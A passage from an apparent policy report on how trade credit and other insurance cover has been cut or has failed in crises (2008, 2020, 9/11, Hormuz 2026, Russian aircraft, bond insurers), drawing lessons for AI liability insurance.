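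The pandemic provides clearer evidence. In March 2020 credit cover in Belgium fell from about €40bn to €31bn, according to central bank figures obtained by the ESRB. Few companies could have published accounts showing the damage by then, so news about individual buyers is unlikely to explain such a fast fall. Cover returned to roughly its old level soon after the government introduced a support scheme in April. The recovery doesn't show whether fear or concern about capital had driven the cuts, because sharing losses with the state relieves both.

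The best evidence for the capital motive is van der Veer's finding that extreme losses spread between markets, because bad debts in one country use up an insurer's capital but reveal little about buyers in an unrelated one. However, his data predate the crisis, and Euler Hermes still made a profit in 2008, so the big insurers were probably protecting capital they still had. Aitken adds that some insurers with cancellable limits did not carry out a round of withdrawals. He attributes the differences to their risk models, business decisions and customers, which suggests that a supplier's cover depended partly on its insurer.

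Under European rules that took effect in 2016, the amount of capital credit insurers must hold depends on their right to cancel. The standard capital charge reflects past losses, which were low partly because insurers cut limits in earlier recessions. The ESRB warns that the required capital is therefore sufficient only if insurers cut limits again. The rules came too late to explain the cuts in 2008, but an insurer that wanted to keep every limit open through the next recession might not have enough capital to do so.

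News about individual companies explains the best-known cancellations of 2008, but fear of a common cause better explains why the cuts were so broad. Everyone knew about the common cause, a recession and scarce credit, but insurers did not know how far the damage would spread or which companies it would reach. The capital motive is also plausible but harder to observe.

### Policies the insurer cannot cancel

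After the crisis, more suppliers wanted limits that insurers couldn't cancel. More than a dozen insurers entered the US export market with such limits, and Euler Hermes, Atradius and Coface added their own versions (Treasury & Risk, 2013). One explanation, based on the model, is that suppliers had just been through a period when their alternatives to shipping were poor. New insurers may also have found non-cancellable cover easier to sell because it depends less on a large private database of buyers.

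Under the "non-cancellable" policies Aitken describes, the insurer cannot withdraw a limit while it is valid, but new deliveries still lose cover automatically if the buyer becomes insolvent, falls too far behind on its payments or gets into grave financial difficulty. The same can happen if the supplier knows other facts that make a loss likely. ICISA, replying to the ESRB, stressed that these conditions are in the policy and do not depend on the insurer's discretion. Such policies would protect a supplier from a cut based only on its customer's sector, but they might not have protected a Woolworths supplier, since an insurer could have argued that a £100m half-year loss was reason enough to expect trouble.

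Insurers that sell excess-of-loss cover also leave much of the work and the smaller losses to the supplier. The deductible usually applies to the supplier's total losses, so the insurer pays only in a bad year. Tokio Marine HCC's policy has a minimum premium of $25,000 and covers up to $50m on any one risk. It typically pays 90% of a loss, or more if the deductible is high enough, and the supplier makes most of the decisions about how much credit each customer gets. Allianz Trade sells such cover to companies with mature credit departments and usually doesn't ask them to request a limit for each buyer. Great American Insurance Group typically collects 80% of the estimated yearly premium when the policy starts and does not refund it.

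The ESRB says that non-cancellable cover costs more because the insurer has to charge for being locked in during a recession. Yet Tokio Marine HCC advertises a lower premium for such cover than for a full-service policy, and Allianz Trade also offers a reduced premium on its excess-of-loss policy. Both can be right, because a guarantee raises the price of the same cover, but these policies leave routine losses with the supplier and include less monitoring. Yang and colleagues also note that most cancellable policies have no deductible, while non-cancellable ones tend to have large ones.

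Small companies most need protection from a single bad debt, but they would find it hard to buy this cover. ICISA says that many of them take out ordinary credit insurance because they lack the staff to assess customers themselves. It calls the right to cancel a "safety valve" for both sides and predicts that many insurers would consider leaving the market if they all had to give it up. ICISA is the insurers' trade association, so it has an interest in saying this, but the model also suggests that suppliers would be less careful if all insurers gave up the right.

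A contract that mixes cancellable and non-cancellable cover may suit more suppliers. Allianz Trade sells an ordinary policy with added non-cancellable limits for a supplier's most important customers. In the model, making part of the cover non-cancellable keeps the supplier out of financial trouble if the insurer cancels the rest, and gives the insurer less to gain from cancelling too readily.

### What liability cover has in place of a shipment

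In the model, cancelling credit cover creates value only because the insurer does it before the supplier ships the goods. Yang and colleagues point out that cancelling afterwards would just move the loss from the insurer to the supplier. Liability insurance often has no equivalent point at which cancelling can still prevent the loss. A developer can decide not to release a new AI model, and a deployer can decide not to add customers, but systems already in use can keep causing harm.

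A claims-made policy can end even later in the sequence, after an AI system has injured someone who has not yet sued. Withdrawing cover at that point cannot prevent the injury, but unlike a cut in a buyer limit, it can remove cover for something that has already happened.

AI liability insurance also differs from trade credit insurance in who bears the uninsured loss. A supplier that ships without insurance risks its own money, so it has good reason to stop, but an AI company can leave some of the loss with outsiders. Suppose an insurer cancels cover for a company that earns 20 from running an AI system with a 40% chance of causing 100 of harm to others. A company with ample assets expects to pay 40, so it shuts the system down. A company with only 30 to lose expects to pay 12, so it keeps the system running, and its victims bear the rest. If the chance of harm is 15%, the activity is worth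 5 on average, but a careful company that can't risk losing 100 may still stop. Cancellation could therefore end some useful activity while the most harmful activity continued.

When a trade credit insurer cancels cover, the supplier can decide to stop shipping. Cancelling AI liability cover could similarly stop an AI system from operating if the law or a customer's contract required insurance, as many countries require it for drivers. The cancellation would then end both the activity and the insurer's exposure to it. The insurer would have no more reason than a credit insurer to consider the benefits of the activity, and if it cancelled cover for a whole sector, safe systems would have to shut down along with dangerous ones.

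Credit insurers are also useful partly because they know more than the insured about the risk, which lies in another company's finances. Yang and colleagues think their argument could extend to other insurance where the insurer knows more, such as cover for disruption at a customer's or supplier's premises. A deployer that relies on someone else's AI model is in a similar position, and an insurer with many such clients might learn of a fault before any one of them did. A developer would normally know more about its own model than its insurer does, so it would learn less from the insurer's right to cancel.

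## State support for credit insurance in 2009 and in 2020

The British government has twice tried to keep credit insurance available in a recession. In 2009 it offered extra cover to suppliers whose limits insurers had already cut, and very few bought it. In 2020 it reinsured the insurers before most of the expected cuts, and total cover hardly changed. The 2020 scheme looks like the better model, but part of that result may be due to the wage subsidies and state-backed loans that kept many of the suppliers' customers out of bankruptcy.

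### Topping up reduced limits in 2009

The government announced the top-up scheme in the April 2009 Budget and opened it on 1 May, with up to £5bn of cover. If an insurer had reduced a limit on a British customer, the supplier could buy six months of state-backed top-up cover through the credit insurers. According to Accountancy Age's *Collapse cover scheme extended*, the top-up could restore the limit to its old level or double what the insurer still offered, whichever was lower, up to £1m.

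This formula suited moderate cuts. Suppose a supplier had a £500,000 limit on a shop. If the insurer cut it to £250,000, the top-up would restore it in full. If the insurer cut it to £100,000, the top-up would raise it only to £200,000. If the insurer withdrew cover altogether, there would be nothing to double, and the supplier would get no help.

Ministers deliberately excluded suppliers that had lost all private cover on a customer. The business secretary, Peter Mandelson, told Insurance Times that the government would not "prop up bad businesses". An insurer that still covered part of the sales was risking its own money, which gave the state some assurance that the customer was sound. But insurers had cut cover for whole sectors, so suppliers to a healthy retailer could also lose all their private cover and not qualify for the state's.

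The top-up cost 2% of the additional limit (Thompson, 2009, *Credit insurance top-up to have limited impact*). If customers pay after 90 days, a fully used limit supports about twice its value in sales over six months, so the fee comes to roughly £1 per £100 of sales. Ordinary cover had cost about 12 pence per £100 in 2007. Insurance Times put the top-up's cost at 4.6% of the goods insured, apparently calculated on a different basis, compared with 1.6% for the French equivalent, Le Cap.

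The government soon had to loosen the terms. At first only suppliers whose limits had fallen since 1 April 2009 could apply, but in June the government moved that date back to 1 October 2008. In August it halved the price to 1%, raised the ceiling to £2m and dropped the £20,000 minimum purchase. CMS's *Further changes to Government credit insurance top-up scheme* reports that by then only 52 companies had bought cover, worth £1.1m in total.

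By early December, 72 suppliers had taken out 104 policies with £18m of cover, according to Accountancy Age's *£5bn government trade credit scheme is branded a failure*. The cover was less than 0.4% of the £5bn available, and the suppliers were about one in 200 of the policyholders Starling had counted. Fabrice Desnos, who ran Euler Hermes in Britain, had expected low take-up from the start but thought the scheme would be a success if it helped a thousand small companies.

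The business department replied that many companies had found other ways to adapt. They probably had, but some suppliers adapted by demanding cash or turning down orders, which the scheme was supposed to prevent.

### Reinsuring the insurers in 2020

In March 2020 the Association of British Insurers (ABI) warned the government that insurers were planning to withdraw large amounts of cover because of the pandemic. Some had already begun. The ABI's analysis of confidential data from insurers suggested that they would withdraw 30% to 50% of cover. According to *Evaluation of the Trade Credit Reinsurance (TCR) scheme* (Meiske, Johnson and colleagues, 2023), a study by the consultancy London Economics for the business department, officials concluded that the 2009 scheme had taken too long to negotiate and had reached too few suppliers. This time they would reinsure existing policies, so that suppliers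 did not have to apply.

The government and the ABI agreed an outline in May, and insurers informally promised to maintain cover. Nine insurers with about 85% of the market signed contracts in September, after the European Commission approved the scheme under its state aid rules. The contracts were backdated to 1 April, but the insurers had kept limits open for about four months without a signed guarantee.

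Sharma (2020), then business secretary, told Parliament that the government would pay 90% of claims up to a total of £3bn, and all claims between £3bn and £10bn. When the government extended the scheme into 2021, it kept its share at 90% up to £10bn.

| Total claims (illustrative) | Insurers' share, 2020 terms | State's share, 2020 terms | Insurers' share, 2021 terms | State's share, 2021 terms |
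|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1bn | £100m | £900m | £100m | £900m |
| £5bn | £300m | £4.7bn | £500m | £4.5bn |
| £10bn | £300m | £9.7bn | £1bn | £9bn |

Under the plan Sharma announced, the state would also take 90% of premiums and return 35% of its share to cover insurers' costs. On a £100 premium, the insurer would keep £10 and get back £31.50. The European Commission did not accept this at first, so until December 2020 the state took the whole premium and repaid operating costs based on each insurer's past figures. The announced split applied only in 2021.

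Under the 2020 terms, an insurer that kept a risky limit open earned nothing beyond its costs and still owed a tenth of any claim. This gave it a reason to cut the limit, unless it hoped to keep the customer for later years. The scheme therefore depended heavily on insurers' promises not to reduce limits for reasons related to Covid-19, to apply the same underwriting standards as before the pandemic, and to pay no dividends or senior bonuses from this business.

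Insurers could still cut a limit because of bad news about a particular customer. In principle, this kept the useful part of the right to cancel and suspended the part that had done the most damage in 2008 and 2009. The distinction must have been hard to apply, since a restaurant chain that ran out of cash during a lockdown was both a bad risk and a casualty of the pandemic. The accounting firm PwC checked the insurers' data every month, and the department found no breaches.

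The government announced the extension on 29 December 2020, two days before the scheme was due to end. The *2021 Trade Credit Reinsurance Scheme Rules*, issued by the business department (BEIS), gave insurers until the next day to confirm that they would take part. Such late decisions are risky because an insurer that expects to lose its reinsurance in January has a reason to cut limits in December. The CBI pointed out that Germany had committed early to a longer period.

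Shortly before the scheme closed in June 2021, the UK government's *Update on the Trade Credit Reinsurance scheme* (2021) credited it with providing about £210bn of cover, protecting more than £575bn of turnover and benefiting over half a million businesses. These figures measure the scheme's size, not its effect. Only 11,456 businesses held policies with the nine insurers, so most of the half a million were presumably those policyholders' customers. The £210bn must include limits that were not all open at once, because the total in force stayed between about £118bn and £128bn throughout.

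### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

That stability is the best evidence that insurers kept their promise, but it doesn't show how much they would have cut cover without the scheme. Meiske and colleagues rejected three possible comparison groups. Companies without credit insurance operated in different markets. Policies outside the scheme often belonged to foreign companies or were not credit insurance. The insurers that stayed out mostly sold policies that did not qualify, and they may have kept cover in place anyway to avoid losing customers to the nine that took part.

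The evaluators therefore interviewed five of the nine insurers and surveyed 600 policyholders by telephone to ask what they would have done. Three insurers gave figures for the cover they would have withdrawn: 20% to 35%, 20% to 25%, and 15% to 20%. One of them said it would have withdrawn only 7% to 10% if it had known how much other support the government would provide. The evaluation uses the full range of 7% to 35%.

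Insurers had also reported each month what their limits would have been without the scheme. In total, actual limits were 8% to 11% higher than these estimates. But half the insurers had entered the same figure for both every month, which the evaluators thought was unlikely to be accurate, and excluding them raised the gap to 31% to 50%. These gaps imply that, without the scheme, insurers would have withdrawn roughly 7% to 10% of the cover in place, or 24% to 33% if those insurers are excluded. These results are close to the two ends of the range from the interviews, but both sets of numbers came from the insurers, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate.

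From these answers, and from what suppliers said they would do without cover, Meiske and colleagues estimate that the scheme preserved about £2.5bn of economic output. About £920m of this came from suppliers that would have stopped some of their trade, and the remaining £1.6bn or so came from further up their supply chains. The estimate is only as reliable as these hypothetical answers. Insurers also had an interest in describing a scheme they had asked for as necessary, although the figures they gave afterwards were lower than the ABI's original forecast. For comparison, private insurers' worldwide exposure fell by about 10% in 2009.

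Total cover can also hold steady while particular suppliers lose theirs, as happened in 2009. In the survey, 30% of policyholders reported that insurers had completely withdrawn cover on more of their customers than in normal times, while 8% reported fewer. The evaluators give this less weight than the insurers' data because policyholders may find it hard to judge such changes over the telephone. That is reasonable for estimating total cover, but the total doesn't show how evenly insurers spread it.

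By March 2022 the scheme had paid £44m on 7,639 claims and made the state a surplus of £212.6m after administrative costs. However, the state had accepted a possible loss of £9.7bn. At the 15% return on capital that Busse and colleagues use, a private reinsurer that held capital against all of that loss would have needed to earn nearly £1.5bn a year. A reinsurer could hold less capital if its other business were unrelated to this risk, but in a pandemic much of it would have been related. The government could offer reinsurance at this price because it did not charge for capital as a private company must.

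### Why the results differed

The two schemes differed in almost every respect, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one feature, but the comparison does make some explanations more convincing than others.

A serious weakness of the 2009 scheme was that it opened after insurers had probably made most of their cuts. The government later admitted suppliers who had lost cover since October, but apart from up to 28 days of retrospective cover, the top-up protected only future sales. Other European governments were late too. *Trade Finance during the Great Trade Collapse* finds that all the state schemes for short-term export cover began after the first quarter of 2009, most of them in the second half of the year. European approval added about three months, and governments that had left this market in the late 1990s had to learn how it worked.

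Approval was slow again in 2020, but insurers kept their credit limits in place while they waited. The government could prevent cuts before its scheme was finished by making a promise that insurers believed. It had to make that promise to the insurers themselves because they decided whether to cut limits. A similar promise to suppliers in October 2008 would have left insurers just as free to cut.

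Price seems to have mattered less. After the government halved the fee to 1% and doubled the ceiling in August 2009, cover rose from £1.1m to £18m, but the number of buyers rose only from 52 to 72. The average purchase grew from about £21,000 to £250,000, so the old terms had apparently discouraged large purchases more than they had discouraged suppliers from buying at all. The lower fee might still have attracted many more suppliers if it had been offered the previous autumn.

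How the 2009 scheme charged for cover was probably a bigger problem than the size of the fee. A flat fee was most attractive to suppliers worried about a customer, so the state could expect to insure the worse risks. In 2020 the state took a share of insurers' whole portfolios, including good customers, and suppliers kept paying their usual premiums. Suppliers didn't need to be aware of the scheme, and only 39% of those surveyed knew about it.

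Comparing France with Britain and Germany in 2020 partly tests whether the design of state support mattered, because all three faced the same pandemic. The French scheme included state guarantees for customers that insurers did not want to cover, similar to the earlier British top-up, which had tried to fill gaps that insurers left. Britain and Germany reinsured existing policies. Insurers told Meiske and colleagues that the French approach had been less successful at keeping the market working normally, and one pointed out that France had not extended it into 2021.

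This supports the case for reinsurance only weakly, because the insurers were likely to prefer a design that protected their own accounts to one that worked around their decisions. Better evidence was hard to get. The British, French and German governments all refused to give InsuranceERM figures for total premiums and claims for its article *Covid-19 trade credit reinsurance schemes remain a mystery*.

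The strongest rival explanation is the government's other pandemic support. Of the policyholders surveyed, 83% used the furlough scheme, which paid part of their employees' wages. London Economics' *Supporting businesses during times of crisis* (2025) estimates that state-backed loans prevented about 100,000 business closures. So few customers failed that claims were bound to be low, which accounts for most of the surplus.

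This explains less of what happened in the spring of 2020, when insurers were already withdrawing cover and the government was still designing its other programmes. Even so, the insurer that lowered its estimate from 20–25% to 7–10% implied that more than half of its planned cuts were due to not knowing what other help was coming. Many insurers also said that they would not have joined the 2021 extension if they had known how much of that help would continue. If the government had made firm commitments on wages and loans early, insurers might therefore have kept a good part of the cover without any reinsurance.

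The 2020 arrangement was never tested by heavy losses, because the expected defaults did not happen. Insurers kept their limits open through fifteen months of uncertainty while paying very few claims. If claims had reached several billion pounds, insurers might have found many more customer-specific reasons to cut limits, and ministers might have been less willing to extend the scheme.

The insurers objected when officials called the scheme a bailout. They said they would have remained solvent without it, partly by withdrawing large amounts of cover. The reinsurance therefore mainly protected suppliers and their customers from the effects of that withdrawal. A liability insurer could not protect itself in this way against claims for harm that its policies already cover, so a state backstop for AI liability insurance might have to keep the insurer itself solvent.

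## Six ways in which cover can fail, and a case of each

When an insurer cut a buyer limit in 2008, the supplier kept its cover for goods already delivered. Holders of other kinds of policy have sometimes fared worse. An insurer can cancel a policy mid-term, decline to renew it, or renew it with a new exclusion. It can also pay up to the limit and stop, refuse a claim or void the whole policy after a loss, or become insolvent. People an AI system has already injured need to know which of these can take away cover for past harm.

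### Cancellation at a few days' notice

Before September 2001, airlines paid about 2 cents per passenger for liability cover against war and terrorism, and insurers could cancel it on seven days' notice. On 17 September, six days after the attacks in the United States, most major insurers gave notice at once, as Wastnage reported at the time. According to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, they offered a replacement policy at $1.25 per passenger with a limit of $50m for harm to third parties, but the banks and leasing companies that financed the aircraft required at least $1bn.

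Airlines would have had to ground their fleets on 24 September, but most governments agreed to cover liability above $50m, for $7.50 per departure. AIG also quickly announced that it would offer private cover of up to $1bn per airline, according to Insurance Journal (2001). FlightGlobal cites an analyst who put the price at about $3.10 per passenger at first and later $2.25, more than a hundred times the old rate.

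The American government's emergency insurance programme lasted far longer than planned. In January 2014 it still insured 44 airlines with 99% of US traffic, according to *Aviation War Risk Insurance*, a report for Congress (Elias, Tang and Webel, 2014). Congress had capped the premiums, so airlines had little reason to leave until private prices fell. By that August the programme's share of traffic was about 4%. Under current law the FAA, the US aviation regulator, can insure an airline for no more than 90 days after its private insurer ends war-risk liability cover.

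The war-risk notices of 2026 are a milder example. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, and Iran threatened to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz. All 12 members of the International Group of P&I Clubs gave 72 hours' notice that they were cancelling parts of their war cover in the Gulf (Dyson, 2026, S&P Global). These clubs are mutual insurers that cover the liabilities of about 90% of the world's ocean-going fleet. One club explained that its own reinsurers had cancelled first (Mertens, 2026, *Notice of Cancellation in respect of non-mutual War Risk Business*). On 12 March another club passed on a 24-hour notice from its reinsurers for voyages through the strait (Beveridge, 2026, *Extension of Cover for War Liabilities in the Persian/Arabian Gulf*).

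These notices did not leave ships uninsured mid-voyage, although several news organisations reported that they had. Lloyd's List's *The Daily View* corrected the story, reporting that insurers honoured existing contracts and that the cancelled cover, mostly for companies that charter ships, was still on sale. In most cases its price had risen from $25,000 a year to at least $30,000 a week. Shipowners' main liability cover, under which club members share each other's losses, could not be cancelled and stayed in force.

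Sources disagree about whether the price and scarcity of insurance kept ships out of the strait. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) calls the withdrawal of cover a major factor. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers, blames the danger to crews. It reported that 88% of the insurers who answered its survey were still willing to cover ships' hulls against war. In the first days, however, a broker told Dyson that an owner might struggle to find anyone to insure a passage through the strait itself.

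The evidence since then mostly supports the insurers. According to S&P Global, a $40bn American reinsurance facility was slow to attract business, which would be odd if a lack of cover had been the main obstacle. The danger was also real, since insurers were still paying for sunken ships in October (Sellers, 2026, *Hormuz sinking hands marine war underwriters another total loss as attacks surge*).

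The Lloyd's Market Association argues that insurers' right to cancel keeps war premiums tiny in peacetime. Credit insurers defend their right to cut limits in much the same way.

### Legal limits on cancelling

American law makes it hard for an ordinary insurer to cancel a business's policy during its term, as insurers did with the airlines. According to the law firm Locke Lord (2019), many states allow such cancellation only after notice and only for reasons listed in statute. These usually include non-payment, fraud and a serious breach of the policy's conditions.

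Most states also allow cancellation after a material change in the risk. Insurance Journal's *When P/C Insurance Carriers Can Cancel* (2014) says a material fact is commonly defined as one that would have led the insurer to decline the risk or charge a different price. An insurer that learned of a dangerous fault in a widely used AI model could argue that every policyholder using the model met this test. A policyholder could reply that its business had not changed and that the insurer had only learned more about the risk, and the statutes leave room for both arguments.

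Most of these limits do not apply to surplus lines insurers (some states say "excess lines"), which are not licensed in the policyholder's state and sell cover that licensed insurers do not want to provide. New York exempts their commercial policies from its rules on cancellation and renewal, according to Big I New York's *Non-Renewal Notice on a Commercial General Liability Insurance Policy*, and the Surplus Line Association of California says California does too. The policy's own terms apply instead. The Big I, an association of insurance agents, describes policies that an insurer could cancel on five days' notice without giving a reason. Maine still requires notice, which one version of the Maine Legislature's *Cancellation and nonrenewal of surplus lines coverage* sets at 14 days. New and unfamiliar risks often start out in this market, so the buyers most likely to need protection from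 cancellation may have the least.

Compulsory insurance can come with stronger rules on cancellation. Under eCFR's *Cancellation, withdrawal, modification, expiration, or replacement of insurance coverage*, the accident liability cover that US airlines must carry stays in force until ten days after written notice, which only gives an airline time to look for another insurer.

### A danger already under way

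Cancellation normally affects only future losses, but a danger may already be unfolding when the notice takes effect. The English High Court had to decide who pays when this happens in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, a judgment of June 2025. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western leasing companies could not recover aircraft they had leased to Russian airlines. The claims covered 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, with an insured value of more than $4.5bn, according to the UK Judiciary's press summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025).

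On 1 March, several insurers gave seven days' notice to end war cover in Russia, and their notices took effect at the end of 8 March. The judge found that the aircraft were lost on 10 March, when Russia banned their export. On a strict reading, those insurers' cover had ended two days before the loss.

He nevertheless held them liable, because the Russian government had already been restraining the aircraft: those of the Aeroflot group from 26 February and the rest from 5 March. English lawyers call the principle "grip of the peril". It applies if

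1. an insured danger deprives the owner of its property while the policy is in force,
2. the owner cannot reasonably prevent what follows, and
3. the loss becomes permanent through the ordinary course of events after cover ends.

The insurers argued that the principle no longer applied once they had given notice. The judge disagreed, because a notice brings forward the date on which cover ends but does not change what the policy covers until then. He relied partly on a case from 1990, when Iraqi forces seized Kuwaiti aircraft on 2 August and a cancellation took effect a week later. He also accepted that the insurers' reading would leave a gap in cover, because a new insurer would cover an aircraft already detained only at a prohibitive price.

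The principle has limits. An earlier court had refused to treat pub closures in the second wave of Covid-19 as a continuation of closures in the first, because each wave was a new situation. The principle also requires cover to be in place when the restraint begins. The leasing company Genesis had agreed to shorten its notice period from seven days to 48 hours and then to 24. Its insurers claimed to have removed Russia from its cover at the start of 3 March, two days before the restraint on its aircraft began. A valid notice would have left Genesis without cover under this principle, but the judge rejected the insurers' arguments that the lead insurer could bind the others.

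*Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (Oddy, 2026) lists several grounds on which war-risk insurers have permission to appeal. They include whether the aircraft were lost, but not the "grip of the peril" doctrine.

The judgment would help AI companies less than it helped aircraft owners. Suppose a faulty AI update goes live on 1 March, cancellation takes effect on 8 March, and the fault injures a customer on 10 March. Even an occurrence policy would probably not pay, because nobody was injured before 8 March. The company would have a much stronger case if the customer had been injured on 5 March and got worse later.

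### Non-renewal and the liability crisis of 1985–86

An insurer that cannot cancel a policy can usually decline to renew it when it expires. It needs no particular reason, although states often require notice. New York, for example, requires at least 60 days for ordinary commercial policies. Because most business policies last a year, an insurer can leave a whole sector within about twelve months without breaking any contracts.

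Cover can fail at renewal, as it did across American liability insurance in 1985 and 1986. Yearly premiums for general liability cover rose from about $6.5bn in 1984 to about $19.4bn in 1986, and towns, day-care centres and nurse-midwives were among those who could not renew at a price they could afford. Many of the state laws on cancelling insurance policies date from this period.

In *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987), the Yale law professor George Priest blamed the courts for that crisis. He argued that since the 1960s judges had made companies liable for more kinds of harm, which had widened the gap between safe and risky companies in the same insurance pool. If half the companies in a pool expect claims of $50,000 a year, half expect $150,000, and the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge each of them $100,000. If the safer companies then leave and pay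 their own claims, the price for the rest rises to $150,000. In a real pool with many levels of risk, each price rise drives out another group, until there may be too few buyers left to insure.

Ralph Winter, an economist, put more weight on insurers' capital in *The Liability Insurance Market* (1991). Insurers lost money on policies they had sold too cheaply in the early 1980s. Raising new capital from investors costs more than keeping profits, so they sold less cover and charged more until profits had rebuilt their capital. Van der Veer found similar behaviour among credit insurers.

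Winter's account better explains why the shortage came suddenly and eased within a few years, even though liability had expanded gradually and mostly stayed expanded. The comparison is imperfect because many states also limited damages in 1986, and Winter's later statistical work fitted the 1980s less well than earlier decades. Priest's account better explains why some buyers suffered much more than others, and why insurers rewrote their policies as well as raising prices.

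If Priest is right, cover for AI companies would become scarce when courts widened liability for AI, and would stay scarce until insurers could again tell good risks from bad. If Winter is right, a costly hurricane season could make AI cover hard to renew even if no AI system had failed, though only for a few years.

For injuries that have already happened, non-renewal is a danger mainly to companies with claims-made policies.

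### Exclusions after a catastrophe

An insurer can keep a customer but stop covering a risk by adding an exclusion to the policy. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers paid for the damage on the ground even though their policies excluded acts of war. The magazine CFO reported that the head of the insurer St. Paul promised not to "hide behind" those exclusions. But two weeks after the attacks, Chubb's chief executive told Congress that reinsurers would renew their contracts only if they excluded terrorism, which would make it impossible for Chubb to offer terrorism cover to its own customers.

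By early 2002, regulators in 45 states had approved a standard exclusion for large terrorism losses. Many bank loans required insurance, and Trout and colleagues describe major construction projects stopping because developers could no longer meet that requirement. In November 2002 Congress passed a law that created a federal backstop and voided the exclusions then in force.

Licensed insurers usually need regulators' approval for new policy wording, but most states approved these exclusions within months, and insurers writing surplus lines generally do not need approval. State regulators have also approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to CSIS.

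Insurers usually add an exclusion at renewal, because changing the terms during the policy period would need the buyer's consent or a clause allowing it. As with non-renewal, buyers risk losing cover for past harm mainly under a claims-made policy, where the exclusion could block a claim made after the insurer added it.

### Limits that run out

A valid claim can also leave much of a loss unpaid because the policy's limit is too low. AerCap, the largest aircraft leasing company, put its loss in Russia at $2.051bn after settlements with Russian airlines and insurers. The aggregate limit on its war cover was $1.2bn, which would have been ample for the loss of ten aircraft but was too small when one decree took all its aircraft there. AerCap had hoped to claim under the "all risks" part of its insurance, but the court found that an act of the Russian government had caused the loss, which made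 it a war loss. Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets Lost* (2026) reports that the ruling entitled AerCap to just over $1bn, compared with about $2bn under the "all risks" part.

Asbestos claims exhausted policy limits more slowly. Workers had breathed in the dust over decades, so manufacturers could claim on many years of old occurrence policies, some sold long before anyone expected such claims. Even so, the money ran out for many companies. RAND counted about 730,000 claimants by the end of 2002 and at least 73 bankrupt companies by mid-2004. Later claimants often had to rely on bankruptcy trusts, many of which paid only a fraction of each claim's value.

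The law does little to stop a limit from running out, but courts decide how many times it applies. The insurers of the World Trade Center argued for years over whether two aircraft hitting two towers were one occurrence or two, when the limit was about $3.5bn per occurrence. A similar dispute could follow an AI failure. Suppose a policy pays up to $10m per occurrence and $50m in total, and a faulty update harms 1,000 customers. The policy pays up to $10m if a court counts one occurrence and up to $50m if it counts 1,000. Either sum might be too little to cover the losses, and in many policies the cost of defending lawsuits comes out of the same limit.

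### Refusal and rescission after a claim

In a rescission, the insurer treats the policy as if it had never existed and returns the premium, usually because the buyer gave false or incomplete information. This goes further than refusing a claim, where the insurer argues that the policy does not cover it. Rescission can remove cover after the harm, the lawsuit and the claim, when it is too late to buy other cover.

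US mortgage insurers, which pay a lender part of its loss when a borrower defaults, rescinded cover on a large scale after 2008. During the housing boom they had let many lenders approve loans for insurance themselves, under agreed rules, without checking the files closely. When defaults rose, the insurers examined the files of loans that had led to claims and found inflated incomes, false statements about who would live in the house, and missing documents. MGIC, one of the largest, told investors that rescissions had saved it about $1.2bn in claim payments in each of 2009 and 2010, up from a negligible amount before 2008.

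Many of these loans did involve fraud, and an insurer should not have to pay for a risk that the buyer disguised. But MGIC and its rivals had accepted premiums on them for years without checking. Lenders such as Countrywide sued the insurers, and some disputes lasted until 2013. Mortgage insurance policies sold since late 2014 generally bar the insurer from rescinding for most misstatements once the borrower has paid on time for three years.

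Rescission is harder to use than cancellation, because the insurer normally has to prove that the false information mattered to its decision. In many American states, a court can also award extra damages against an insurer that refuses a claim in bad faith. But these rules protect policyholders through individual lawsuits, which are slow. An insurer facing thousands of claims from one cause gains a great deal by looking for errors in every application, even if it loses some of the cases.

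AI companies would be exposed to this because their insurance applications describe systems that change quickly. A deployer might truthfully state in January that a person reviews every decision its system makes, then stop the reviews in June. The insurer's right to refuse a claim in September would depend on whether the policy required the deployer to report changes.

### Insurers that could not cancel

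The bond insurers of 2008 give serious reason to doubt that non-cancellable cover would solve much of this problem. A bond insurer guarantees that investors will receive interest and principal on time if the borrower cannot pay. The guarantee is irrevocable and lasts for the life of the bond, often decades. Investors accept a lower interest rate in return for the guarantee, so they need to know that it will still be there when the borrower weakens.

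MBIA and Ambac, the two largest bond insurers, had guaranteed about $1.2tn of debt by the end of 2007, with capital of roughly 1% of that amount. For most of their history they had insured the debt of American towns and states, which rarely default. In the 2000s they also guaranteed securities backed by mortgages, including bundles of other mortgage securities. Their models assigned a very low probability to heavy losses on these. In effect they made the same mistake as an insurer that holds $90m of capital against an event costing $10bn across many policyholders at once.

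When house prices fell, the two bond insurers could not cut limits or give notice, because they had guaranteed every future payment at the start. Fitch removed Ambac's top credit rating in January 2008, and other agencies downgraded both companies in June. Because the rating was most of what issuers had paid for, the insured bonds lost much of the benefit of the guarantee even where the insurer had not missed a payment. The share of new US municipal bonds that carried insurance fell from about half before the crisis to less than a tenth by 2010.

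Some guarantees then failed outright. Ambac's regulator suspended payments on its worst policies in 2010 and allowed them to resume in 2012 at 25% of each claim in cash. FGIC, another large bond insurer, began paying 17% of each claim in 2013 and deferred the rest, which depended on how much money remained. State funds that pay the claims of insolvent insurers did not help, because they generally exclude bond insurance. They also usually exclude surplus lines insurers.

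The credit insurers survived the same crisis with their finances largely intact, at the expense of suppliers that lost cover. The comparison suggests that the right to cancel helps an insurer stay able to pay, which protects every policyholder with a valid claim. An AI insurer that gave up this right could promise more than it could pay.

The right to cancel would not have saved the bond insurers' customers. If Ambac had been able to end its guarantees in 2007, it might have survived, but holders of the bonds it insured would have lost their protection completely instead of receiving part of it late. The losses on the mortgages would have been just as large. Assured Guaranty, which sold the same kind of irrevocable guarantee but had insured few of the repackaged mortgage deals, kept paying claims and bought one of its rivals in 2009. The others were ruined because they had a large exposure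 to one shared cause and very little capital behind it. An insurer can keep a non-cancellable promise if it limits how much cover it sells against a single cause and charges enough to hold capital for the worst case. Doing so would make AI cover scarcer and more expensive from the start.

An insurer can also fail in more than one way at once. The mortgage insurer PMI rescinded many policies and still ran out of money, and from October 2011 its regulator had it pay only half of each claim in cash.

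| How cover fails | Case | Can it remove cover for harm already done? | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
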